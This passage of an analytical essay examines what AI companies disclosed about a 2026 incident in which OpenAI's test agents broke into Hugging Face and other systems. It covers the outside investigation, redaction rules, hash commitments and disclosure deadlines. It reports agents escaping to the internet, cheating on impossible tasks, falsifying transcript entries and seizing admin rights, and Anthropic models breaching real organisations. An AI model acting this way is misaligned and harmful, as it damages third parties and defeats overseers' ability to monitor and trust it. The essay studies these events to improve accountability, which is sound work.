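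The missing flaw numbers in OpenAI's report are harder to defend. Security researchers give known flaws a number in a public catalogue, called a CVE number, so that everyone can check whether they have fixed the same one. The report gives two, both for the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, and the company says those attacks didn't contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. It gives none for the flaws that did contribute. Willison points out that JFrog's release notes for a fixed version of Artifactory list eight CVE numbers credited to OpenAI staff, but a reader of the report has to work out which number belongs to which step. JFrog had published the numbers by late August, so secrecy can't be the reason for the omission, which may just be an oversight.

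OpenAI took a reasonable middle course with the agents' messages. It published short excerpts, marked many of its cuts with dots, and replaced the identity of a dataset's owner with a description in square brackets. Few of the excerpts would teach an attacker anything, and some reflect badly on the company's models. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, and then thought of its goal. Others refused to take part. Readers can't tell from these excerpts how common either response was, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose them.

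The missing prompt matters more. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, which a company can use unchanged or adapt. OpenAI didn't answer Forlini's question about the prompt. If the company used a standard one, it could have said so in a sentence. If it added an instruction never to give up, for instance, that instruction would be part of the cause.

OpenAI's experiments suggest that the prompt's wording could matter. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. Because both changed together, the result doesn't show how much of the drop was due to the prompt. In the report, OpenAI describes the usual prompts for testing research models only as "lightweight" and "generic".

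Safety is a possible but rather weak reason for withholding the prompt. A prompt that brings out a model's full hacking ability might also work on models anyone can download, but OpenAI could have paraphrased it, as the company in the worked example did with the cause of its incident. The omission spares OpenAI questions about its own instructions, though nobody outside OpenAI can know whether that was the motive.

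"Organization 1" is a firm that stores software for its customers. The agents found one customer's leaked credentials and used that customer's account to store files, including credentials and attack code. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had affected the firm beyond this account. The firm has an interest in staying anonymous because readers tend to assume that any company named in a report of a hack was hacked.

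That happened to Modal, a cloud computing company. The agents had taken over a program that one of Modal's customers had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. After Reuters reported Modal's involvement, Hugging Face amended its account to clarify that Modal's own infrastructure hadn't been breached, as Forlini (2026) describes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The next day, Hugging Face also corrected what it had written about ExploitGym's maintainers, who played no part in running OpenAI's test. Both mistakes could have harmed the reputations of organisations that had done nothing wrong.

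But OpenAI named Modal and not Organization 1, although the two were in much the same position, most likely because Modal's part was already public. OpenAI may also have withheld Organization 1's name for safety at first, since the account had contained stolen credentials that anyone could download, but it began removing those files in July. OpenAI could have explained in one sentence which reason applied. It did describe the firm's line of business, so the label "Organization 1" hides less than it seems to.

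In July OpenAI also mentioned two more accounts, on two other services, that its models had only read. The August report doesn't describe them. OpenAI had promised to notify the services' owners directly, which is probably enough for the owners, but the public got a less complete list in August than in July.

### The date OpenAI found out

The least technical omission, the timing of OpenAI's discovery, is also the hardest to justify. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", without saying that its alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public and six days after the intrusion ended. A reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI caught its own agents before anyone else noticed. On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had touched OpenAI's data. It recognised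 the connection to its own agents on 20 July, when the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

Forlini still listed the date of this discovery as unknown on 29 July. The Black Hat talk later made it clear, and Willison (2026) sets out the talk's chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Publishing the date would not have helped attackers, and OpenAI knew the date when it wrote the first announcement. OpenAI may have wanted to finish its review before committing to a chronology, but it could still have given the date of the alert and marked the rest as provisional.

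The final report is much franker. OpenAI admits that in late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. These facts are embarrassing and have no obvious use to an attacker, so a company that withheld things mainly to protect itself would have left them out first. Neither concealment nor caution therefore explains all of OpenAI's omissions.

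### When AI models refuse to examine the evidence

Hugging Face had trouble analyzing its evidence long before it had to decide what to publish. It first tried to sort through more than 17,000 logged events with leading commercial AI models, which meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they can't distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". Its later report named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused a large part of the work.

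The investigators turned instead to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They reconstructed the timeline in hours, when they would normally have expected it to take days. No provider could block the requests, and none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

That second advantage would have mattered even if the commercial models had handled the requests. Raw logs from a break-in often contain working passwords and customers' information, so sending the logs to an outside provider discloses that data to another company. An organisation may remove such details from its public report after it has already uploaded them to someone else's servers.

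Hosted models should still have safeguards, because a request to explain an attack command looks the same whether it comes from the victim or from a beginner who hopes to reuse it. Hugging Face wrote that it wasn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models. It advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. But a small company may lack the hardware or the staff, and attackers can also use any public model capable of this analysis.

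Providers can also approve defenders in advance, so that a model answers their requests more freely. After the attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. These schemes apply tiered access to a model instead of a document. The access would have been more useful to Hugging Face on 13 July than on 21 July, and a company shouldn't have to apply for it during an emergency.

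### GTG-1002 and indicators of compromise

OpenAI's agents attacked by accident, and after July the company could stop them. But a hostile government's hackers are likely to continue after being exposed, so other potential victims need to know what to look for. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign it called GTG-1002. According to the wiki page *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, a group linked to China had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to scout and attack about 30 targets.

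Security researchers complained that Anthropic's report lacked indicators of compromise, such as network addresses or file fingerprints linked to the attackers. Companies that Anthropic hadn't contacted could have searched their own logs for these to check whether they had been attacked too. Outside experts also had less evidence to check Anthropic's account against.

There are legitimate reasons to withhold indicators. Attackers read these reports and can abandon an address the day it is published. Some indicators identify the victim. An AI developer may also have fewer indicators than a victim does, since it sees what the attackers asked its model to do but not necessarily what reached the target's machines. Outsiders cannot judge whether any of these reasons applied to GTG-1002. Even if they did, Anthropic could have stated which kinds of indicator it held and whether it had given them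 to the targets, governments or security companies.

The wiki page mainly covers a case that an outside firm, Gambit Security, disclosed after recovering the attacker's own materials. A single operator used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. A firm like Gambit has no model to protect and can decide for itself which traces to release, though it may have security services to sell.

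Even a full list of indicators might do less against AI agents than against earlier attackers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. They gave instructions from points on ordinary public services and kept moving those points. Blocking one address would have blocked either something the agents were about to abandon or a website that the defender's own staff used. Indicators from this attack are most useful for finding out whether the agents also visited other companies in July. A description of how the agents behave will probably stay useful for longer in stopping future attacks.

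### Does detail arm attackers?

The July attack provides some evidence for restraint. On 19 July agents noticed that one of OpenAI's machines had a recently published Linux flaw. They fetched a publicly available exploit, adapted it and took control of the machine, according to OpenAI's report. Agents had also read ExploitGym's public paper and code, which made it easy to work out how to produce answers without solving the tasks. Automated attackers can read far more of what defenders publish than human attackers can, and can try it out at once.

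The same attack also shows that secrecy may achieve little. The agents found several flaws in both Artifactory and Hugging Face's systems that nobody had described publicly, so leaving details out of earlier incident reports would not have kept these flaws from them. Shevlane and Dafoe's test is whether attackers would find the knowledge independently, and they more often would when models can search for flaws themselves. OpenAI expects other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

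Some of the evidence was public because the agents had left files in open repositories. The security company HiddenLayer based its *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* on more than 500 of these files, and anyone else could have copied them while they were there. A company can't keep such material secret by leaving it out of a report, but listing where to find it would still save attackers the search.

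Defenders used the published detail. Elastic, which sells security software, matched each stage of the attack to alarms that its customers could switch on. These alarms are triggered by types of behaviour, such as a program collecting credentials, so an account of the stages is more important for this purpose than the exact commands. Elastic has an interest in showing that its product works, and its post doesn't prove that the alarms would have stopped the agents. Evidence that attackers had used the same publications would be harder to find, because attackers have no reason to announce it.

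Describing an exploit without publishing its code mainly stops beginners, since a skilled attacker can often write the code from a good description. That has been a sensible approach because there are many more beginners than skilled attackers. But if a beginner can give the description to an AI model and get working code back, withholding the code protects less, and descriptions like OpenAI's become more hazardous than they used to be. Safeguards on commercial models should slow this down, as they slowed Hugging Face, but a model that runs on the attacker's own computer may have none. This risk is a reason to make sure a fix is available before publishing even a description, but it isn't much of a reason to stay silent afterwards, when the people still at risk are those who don't know they need to update.

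### Details that help defenders at little cost

The useful details that are least risky to publish are the name of the flawed software, the number of each flaw and the version that fixes it. Once the fix is out, attackers can learn most of this from the software maker's release notes, but a busy administrator may not realise that one of dozens of updates fixes a flaw that AI agents have already exploited. The report should also match each flaw's number to the step in which the attackers exploited it. OpenAI didn't do this.

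Publishing exact times also carries little risk. OpenAI's table gives the times of nearly 70 events to the minute, and another company could check its own logs for anything odd on the same evening. A report can also describe the kinds of outside service that the agents used. In July, OpenAI listed several kinds, including sites for sharing text and for taking screenshots of web pages, without naming any specific site. Administrators could then look for a server that had suddenly begun to contact such sites, and the sites' operators, who had done nothing wrong, didn't have to answer questions from the press.

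People whose passwords or keys the attackers may have taken need to know before anyone else. In its first notice, before it knew the extent of the damage, Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their access tokens. A company can say which kinds of credentials the attackers reached and whether it has cancelled them. It should never publish a working credential or link to a place where stolen ones can be found.

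A company should be more selective about publishing indicators of compromise, the traces an attack leaves behind. The OpenAI report gives the names of two accounts that agents created on the company's own copy of Artifactory. The names are of little use to anyone else unless the agents chose the same ones elsewhere. An address from which agents contacted many companies would be far more useful. If the attacker is still active, the company can give such traces to likely targets and security firms first, and publish them once the attacker has moved on or the targets have had time to search for them. Samples of the attack code should go only to people who need them to build defences, such as the maker of the attacked software.

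The report should also give some space to failed attempts. Most of the agents' 17,600 actions achieved nothing, and in one case OpenAI reports that Hugging Face's systems refused an agent that tried to extend its access with stolen credentials. Other companies can learn from these failures which protections are worth the effort, but attackers can also learn which approaches to skip. The company should therefore describe the protection that worked and leave out the attempts that nearly defeated it.

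Missed warnings are the most embarrassing details to publish, but publishing them creates almost no security risk. Any laboratory that tests hacking ability could face the decision that staff faced on 27 June, when they let the ExploitGym run continue after an alarm, and it will handle such an alarm better if it knows what followed. A report should therefore include what the alarm showed, who assessed it and why they let the test continue. OpenAI disclosed the date, the alarm and the decision, but not the reasoning behind the decision.

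## How can outsiders check evidence that stays secret?

A company can let an outsider compare its account of an incident with evidence that the public never sees. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three researchers into its offices to read the agents' transcripts. Anthropic plans to let outside reviewers read fuller versions of its safety reports and judge what it removed from the public versions. A company can also publish a fingerprint of a secret file, so that anyone who receives the file later can tell whether it has changed.

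### Three investigators at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026 OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits that ended on 16 August. They were unpaid, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

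The agreement limited them to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the agents' main actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test they were taking, ExploitGym, contribute to their behaviour?

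The first six resemble questions that METR proposed in July for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh and also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. That period left out the agents' misbehaviour in training since May and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

This list overlaps only partly with the seven questions the public needs answered after an incident. It covers what happened, which systems were involved and some of the reasons. The investigators couldn't assess how far the agents had got into the systems they attacked, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned repairs were adequate. They also couldn't examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's answer on whether it can happen again.

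OpenAI's own report omitted the task prompt, but the investigators paraphrase it. Each agent was told to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, so the shortcut the agents were looking for was forbidden. The prompt's exact wording is still secret.

### Has the company handed over everything?

An investigator who sees only what the company selects can reach a false conclusion from genuine evidence. At OpenAI, the investigators could check whether their set of transcripts of individual runs was complete, because they also had a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents wrote all the messages, so a complete set of transcripts should show an agent writing each one.

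OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators picked 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could identify the author for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and identified the author for six. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

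In mid-August OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. OpenAI had found these with a simple search for agents that had used the message board, which left less room for misjudging what was relevant. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them. For six more they found the likely author but not the action, and they could not trace the last one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could read a bit over 90% of the activity.

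The investigators did not discover until their third visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. If they had published after the first visit, their report would have used only a minority of the evidence and missed one of its main findings.

This test requires a second record to compare with the first. Another company's logs can serve as one, and in this case the transcripts matched Hugging Face's account of when it had locked the agents out. But a near miss inside a laboratory may leave only one record, and then an investigator cannot easily tell whether part of it is missing.

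Even at OpenAI, the investigators had to take some things on trust. They couldn't search the company's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. They saw no sign that the transcripts had been redacted, but relied on OpenAI's assurance that they hadn't been. They saw only one transcript from between 26 June and 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical step from that period. They could question OpenAI's researchers, and spoke to nine in some depth, but they couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away.

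A less obvious weakness is that OpenAI's own model did most of the reading. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so three people could not have read them in six days. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol instead, after OpenAI had switched off safeguards that got in the way. Hugging Face had run into similar problems with other providers' safeguards. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

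The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious. The investigators found no deliberate lies, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed any. A model with public weights might have provided a second opinion while the transcripts stayed on OpenAI's machines, though it would probably have made mistakes too, perhaps different ones.

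### What OpenAI could remove

The investigators had the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't already public. When it wanted something removed, the two sides tried to agree on how to describe the kind of material removed. If they couldn't agree and the material was important, the investigators would have to say so in a redaction statement at the top of the report.

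In a redaction statement, an outside reviewer says publicly whether the removed material mattered to the conclusions. The one in this report is favourable to OpenAI. It states that OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions" except where the text notes an omission.

Such a statement is useful mostly for its effect on the company before publication. If the company insists on removing something important and won't let the report mention the gap, the report will carry a warning on its first page, so the company is usually better off accepting a short description of what it removed. But the statement covers only the investigators' conclusions, which addressed only seven questions. The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's repairs, so OpenAI could have removed a fact showing that they were inadequate without making the statement false.

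OpenAI's most visible restriction was on quoting the agents' chains of thought. The investigators' private report to the company had over 100 verbatim excerpts, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. They paraphrased others in curly brackets, with angle brackets around any words whose meaning they were guessing at. This is a good convention because readers can see at a glance which words are the model's, but a paraphrase can't replace the original. The investigators left out one piece of reasoning that another specialist might have understood, because it wasn't among the 30 and they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

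The report gives intellectual property as the reason for a redaction or restriction in eleven passages, including the one on the limit on excerpts, and never gives danger as a reason. A few other omissions protect the names of outside services or accounts. The material OpenAI removed as intellectual property includes details of how it trained and used the main model, the size of the agents' budgets, and how often their containers (the isolated environments in which they ran) reset themselves.

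These are commercial reasons for withholding evidence, and OpenAI deserves some credit for letting the report label them as such instead of calling everything a safety matter. None of the reasons given for the company's redactions was protecting the public from attackers. But the count doesn't show that the transcripts were harmless, because they came from a hacking test and the investigators may have left the most dangerous parts out of their drafts before OpenAI saw them.

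OpenAI's commercial reasons for secrecy are easier to accept for the details of how it trains a model, which are valuable to competitors, than for another 70 short excerpts of reasoning. A competitor would probably have gained less from the excerpts, although they might have contained hints about OpenAI's methods.

The redactions also made some of the investigators' results impossible to check. They estimate that resets erased around 3% to 4% of the agents' activity on the board. Their first calculation gave 7.5%, which they believe is too high, but OpenAI redacted their reasons. The investigators also warn that they may have rounded the numbers in a chart of the resets in a way they deliberately don't describe. They consider the missing details about resets immaterial to understanding the incident, and they are probably right, but a reader who wants to know how complete the evidence was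 has to take the lower figure on trust.

### How Anthropic's policy treats redactions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's models. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has detailed rules on redaction and outside review of Risk Reports. Anthropic promises to publish these reports every three to six months to explain what dangers its models pose and how it is dealing with them. The rules don't cover incident reports or require Anthropic to let anyone review its account of a particular incident, but they are specific enough to be adapted for that purpose.

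Anthropic aims to keep redactions to a minimum and gives four reasons for making them:

- to comply with the law or with contracts
- to protect intellectual property and other confidential business information
- to protect public safety
- to protect individuals' privacy

Embarrassment isn't on the list, but Anthropic doesn't limit itself to these reasons, and "confidential business information" could cover a good deal.

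Anthropic must disclose the existence of each redaction. This requirement is new in version 3.4, although Anthropic says its previous Risk Report already met it. The company also aims to give a brief reason for each redaction, and warns that many of these reasons will be "very high-level". A black box labeled "intellectual property" could meet this standard, which is weaker than the one the Freedom of Information Act sets for US agencies.

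Outside review should make up for some of this vagueness. Anthropic says it is working towards regular public reviews of its Risk Reports and calls the practice an experiment. It commits to a review only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is automating the research. A report on a less capable model could therefore be heavily redacted without requiring a review. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for a public or private review of any Risk Report.

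A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important in judging the overall risk, so that someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agreed with the conclusions. This would be a useful test for incident reports too. In the worked example of the chatbot that gave advice about toxic substances, readers couldn't judge the chemists' grading without seeing the answers, so the report would be significantly redacted on that point, even if there were good reasons to withhold them. Withholding the account names would be less of a problem, since readers don't need them to understand the number of accounts.

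Anthropic's chief executive, its board, the Trust or the company officer responsible for the policy decides whether a report meets the definition. All of them except perhaps the Trust have an interest in thinking that the public version is clear enough. Anthropic's main safeguard against this is its own staff, at least 200 of whom receive the full report and can object if they think the public version hides too much. Until July, all employees with regular clearance received the full report. Most now get a version with minimal redactions, because Anthropic decided that some information was too sensitive to share so widely.

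An outside reviewer must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust has to approve the choice. The reviewer gets the full report, apart from anything that Anthropic has to remove to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers, so possibly no single outsider will read the whole report. It asks for public comments within 30 days. These have to cover the report's reasoning and also four questions about the redactions:

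1. **Scope:** What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. **Justification:** Does the reviewer generally agree with the reasons it gave?
3. **Balance:** Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
4. **Materiality:** Does any redaction matter to a point on which the reviewer disagrees with the report?

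The second and third questions go further than the redaction statement in the OpenAI investigation. Readers can learn from that statement whether important material is missing without explanation, but not whether the investigators thought OpenAI's reasons were good. A reviewer at Anthropic could write that the company had removed something for commercial reasons and should have published it.

The fourth question is oddly narrow because it covers only redactions that matter to a disagreement. A reviewer might agree with a Risk Report only because of evidence that Anthropic has redacted, and the public couldn't check that evidence. The OpenAI statement handles this case better because it refers to all the investigators' conclusions, including those that favour the company.

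| | OpenAI investigation | Anthropic's review of Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders examine | Transcripts and messages from the incident | Anthropic's finished report |
| What they ask | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI | The quality of the report and its redactions |
| What they can't publish | Any non-public information that OpenAI redacts | Confidential information |
| What they say about redactions | Whether important material is missing without explanation | Their extent, reasons, balance and relevance to any disagreement |

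The first row of the table matters most for incidents. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering a reviewer's questions, but it doesn't promise access to the logs behind the report. A reviewer could therefore confirm that every redaction was fair without noticing that the report described the logs wrongly. This is less serious for a Risk Report, which is largely an argument about what a model might do, because an expert can often find the weak step in an argument by reading it. An incident report is mainly about what a model did, and reading it more carefully won't reveal that an event is missing.

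METR has already tried this kind of review on Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, which assess whether a model might secretly undermine the work of the people who rely on it. Anthropic (2026) published the "external-facing version" of its report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February, two weeks before it adopted its current system of Risk Reports. The trial is useful experience for reviewing a safety argument, but less useful for investigating an incident, where the reviewer may have to work out in a few days which of a company's logs matter.

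### Hash commitments

Investigators need the company's permission to see its files. A company can use a hash commitment to bind itself to a particular version of a file before anyone else has seen it.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, or hash. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. With a common hash function called SHA-256, the fingerprint of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a long, unpredictable file from its fingerprint, or to create two different files with the same fingerprint.

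The company in the worked example could use a hash commitment as follows:

1. On 22 March it copies its 40 dangerous transcripts into one file.
2. It adds a long string of random characters to the file and calculates the fingerprint.
3. It publishes the fingerprint with a short description of the file, in a place where it can't later change the date, such as a newspaper or a regulator's register. It keeps the file and the random characters secret.
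4. In September it gives the regulator the file, including the random characters. The regulator calculates the fingerprint and compares it with the published one.

If the two match, the regulator has the same file that the company had in March, because deleting even a comma would make them differ.

The random characters protect secrets that people could guess. Suppose the company published the fingerprint of the toxic substance's name alone, so that it could prove later that it had known the name in March. A reader with a list of several thousand toxic substances could calculate all their fingerprints in well under a second and see which one matched. A number would be even easier to guess. If the company published the fingerprint of the number of usable answers, and that number was 6, the SHA-256 fingerprint would begin with e7f6c011, and anyone could find the match by trying every number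 from 0 to 40. With enough random characters added to the secret, there are far too many combinations to try.

A full transcript is much harder to guess than a number, but the random characters are worth adding there too. Otherwise, someone with a copy of a conversation could calculate its fingerprint and confirm that it was among the company's dangerous ones. The company also has to store the random characters as carefully as the file, since nobody can check the commitment without them.

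A separate fingerprint for each of the 40 transcripts would be better still, because anyone checking a single combined fingerprint needs all 40. With separate fingerprints, the company could publish a harmless transcript and show that it hadn't altered it, while keeping the six usable answers secret. But redaction changes the file, so a redacted transcript won't match its fingerprint, and the public can only check records that are safe to release in full. For the rest, someone with access to the original has to confirm that the redactions are the only changes.

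This method works best for secrets that will eventually be safe to publish, such as software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic used hash commitments for unpatched flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. Once a fix is available, the company can publish the fingerprinted file, and anyone can check that it had the same file in April. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the file describes a serious flaw, a trivial one or nothing at all. A toxin recipe may never be safe to publish, so only people whom the company or the law trusts with the recipe could ever check its fingerprint.

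### What a matching fingerprint doesn't prove

A fingerprint can show that a file hasn't changed since a certain date, but not that its contents were true to begin with. At least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained entries that the agents had falsified. The cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a hash commitment wouldn't have exposed any of them. If OpenAI had calculated such a transcript's fingerprint the moment the run ended, it would still have matched in August, because the false entries were already in the file.

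A fingerprint can only reveal changes made after it is calculated. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July the agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that held the board, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages before the copy was made. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had done so to any significant extent, but couldn't rule it out. A fingerprint calculated on 20 July would have exposed later changes by OpenAI's staff, but not earlier changes by the agents. Companies should therefore calculate fingerprints automatically while a system is running, and store them where neither the agents nor the people responsible for the test can change them.

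A hash commitment doesn't prove that a file is complete. A company with 40 dangerous transcripts could leave the worst five out of the file. It could also write two accounts of the cause, one blaming a software update and the other an employee, publish hashes of both, and later reveal only the account that suited it. To prevent this, the company should number its commitments and say what each one covers when it publishes them. An outsider should then check all of them, including those that don't favor the company.

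These weaknesses are a reason to combine hash commitments with investigators. In the first days after an incident, a company could give investigators a list with the fingerprint of every transcript from the affected test. When the transcripts arrived weeks later, the investigators could confirm that nobody had edited them since and count how many were still missing. At OpenAI, a list like this would have shown at once how many runs were missing from the first batch. The investigators would still have had to work out which runs mattered, and the message board was a better guide to that.

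### Does the company's control defeat independence?

A sceptic could argue that investigators are not independent if the company helps to set their questions and can edit their answers, and that they only make the company's account more credible. Much in OpenAI's terms supports this view. The company chose the dates and excluded its own repairs from the investigation. The one question it added was whether the test was partly to blame. The investigators concluded that it was, because many of its tasks were impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. That conclusion seems sound, but the test's flaws are a more comfortable subject for OpenAI than whether its staff should have stopped the test earlier.

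In addition to the redactions, the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. The redaction statement doesn't cover emphasis, which is a large part of what makes a summary fair. Moving a sentence from the first page to a footnote wouldn't count as a redaction, but far fewer people would read it.

Wijk and colleagues are open about the pressure they were under, though they too discuss it in a footnote. METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it doesn't want to discourage them from sharing information about misbehaving models. The investigators were "consciously aware" that a report could make developers less willing to invite outsiders after a serious incident. They write that this influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions, but that they stand by their substantive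 claims. Readers therefore know that the investigators took OpenAI's likely reaction into account, but can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been different.

The history of the drafts provides some evidence on the other side. On 3 August the investigators asked for a broader set of data and offered to go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting the data would take much longer. In the draft they submitted on 7 August, the investigators warned that they had seen only a minority of the relevant activity. Five days later OpenAI confirmed the problem and invited them back to examine a far more complete set. OpenAI may have had scientific reasons, and its own understanding of the attack was still changing. But a company about to publish its own account has an obvious interest in avoiding a public warning that the outsiders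 saw less than half the evidence.

This suggests that the right to describe gaps in the evidence matters more than the right to publish particular excerpts. If OpenAI had been able to redact the scope of the investigation, the number of transcripts or the investigators' doubts about them, it could have supplied a flattering selection without outsiders knowing. It accepted terms that prevented the worst of this, but kept enough control to make the report less informative. Still, I would be surprised if a report written mainly to please the company had included so many reasons to doubt its findings.

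Air-crash investigators don't have to make such bargains, because an airline can't make its cooperation depend on the tone of the report. METR had no power to enter OpenAI's offices without permission, so without a negotiated investigation, outsiders would probably have had only OpenAI's account. The investigation was clearly better than that, but more limited than one by a body that could choose its own questions and demand the files.

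Companies could improve the terms without publishing anything dangerous. They could let investigators examine the repairs as well as the incident, and restrict redactions to a short list of reasons. They could also adopt Anthropic's second and third questions, so that investigators say publicly whether they accept those reasons. The agreement should also bar the company from editing the redaction statement. A company that signed such terms before an incident would find it harder to narrow them afterwards, when it knew what the investigators were likely to find.

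METR agreed in September 2026 to carry out an investigation at Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's rules for Risk Reports don't automatically apply to this investigation, so the redaction terms depend on what METR and Anthropic negotiated. The most informative points to compare with the OpenAI investigation will be who chose the questions, whether those questions cover Anthropic's safeguards and repairs, and whether METR can say that it disagrees with a redaction.

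## When should withheld evidence be released?

Outside investigators can read secret evidence within weeks of an incident, but the public may wait for months and will never see some of it. The right delay depends on why the evidence is dangerous. Software researchers have an established timetable for publishing flaws, but AI companies have largely had to invent their own for other kinds of evidence. Some of their delays in the summer of 2026 protected victims, but others protected only the company.

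### The 90-day deadline

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual procedure for software flaws, has four steps:

1. The finder tells the software's maker about the flaw in private.
2. The maker writes a fix and sends it to users.
3. Meanwhile, a deadline runs from the day of the private notice.
4. The finder publishes the details, either some time after the fix or when the deadline passes without one.

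Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for flaws, gives makers 90 days to release a fix before it publishes the details. If the maker releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the maker gets seven days instead of 90. For example, if the team reports an ordinary flaw on 1 March and the maker fixes it on 20 April, the team publishes the details on 20 May. If there is still no fix on 30 May, the team publishes anyway, even though users are still exposed.

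A deadline pressures the maker to fix a flaw by threatening to publish it even if it is still unfixed, though doing so looks reckless. The maker pays for the repair, while its customers bear most of the risk of delay and can't complain because they don't know about the flaw. Without a deadline, the maker can keep asking for more time. The threat is credible because the finder has the details and doesn't work for the maker.

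In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it also publicly announces that it has found a problem, about a week after privately notifying the maker. The announcement names the maker, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details. This alerts users early while giving attackers very little information.

AI makes both periods harder to choose. In July, OpenAI's agents used a recently published Linux exploit, so users who install fixes slowly may need more than 30 days' grace. But models can also find flaws by themselves, so a flaw may not stay secret for 90 days, which weakens the case for giving the maker that long to fix it. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

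OpenAI's dealings with JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, illustrate the procedure and one of its limits. On 5 July 2026 OpenAI found that somebody had taken over its copy of Artifactory, and it reported the flaw to JFrog the next day, according to OpenAI's technical report. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. From 8 July agents reached the internet through a separate, previously unknown flaw, so reporting the first one could not have prevented their escape. OpenAI was sensible not to name Artifactory while JFrog was still working on a fix, but as a result, administrators who ran Artifactory didn't know for about a week after the announcement that they should take precautions.

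### Anthropic's four intrusions during testing

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began to search the transcripts of its own hacking tests. It found six runs, out of 141,006, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments.

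The six runs made up three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose website shared a name with the test's fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The package ran on 15 systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.
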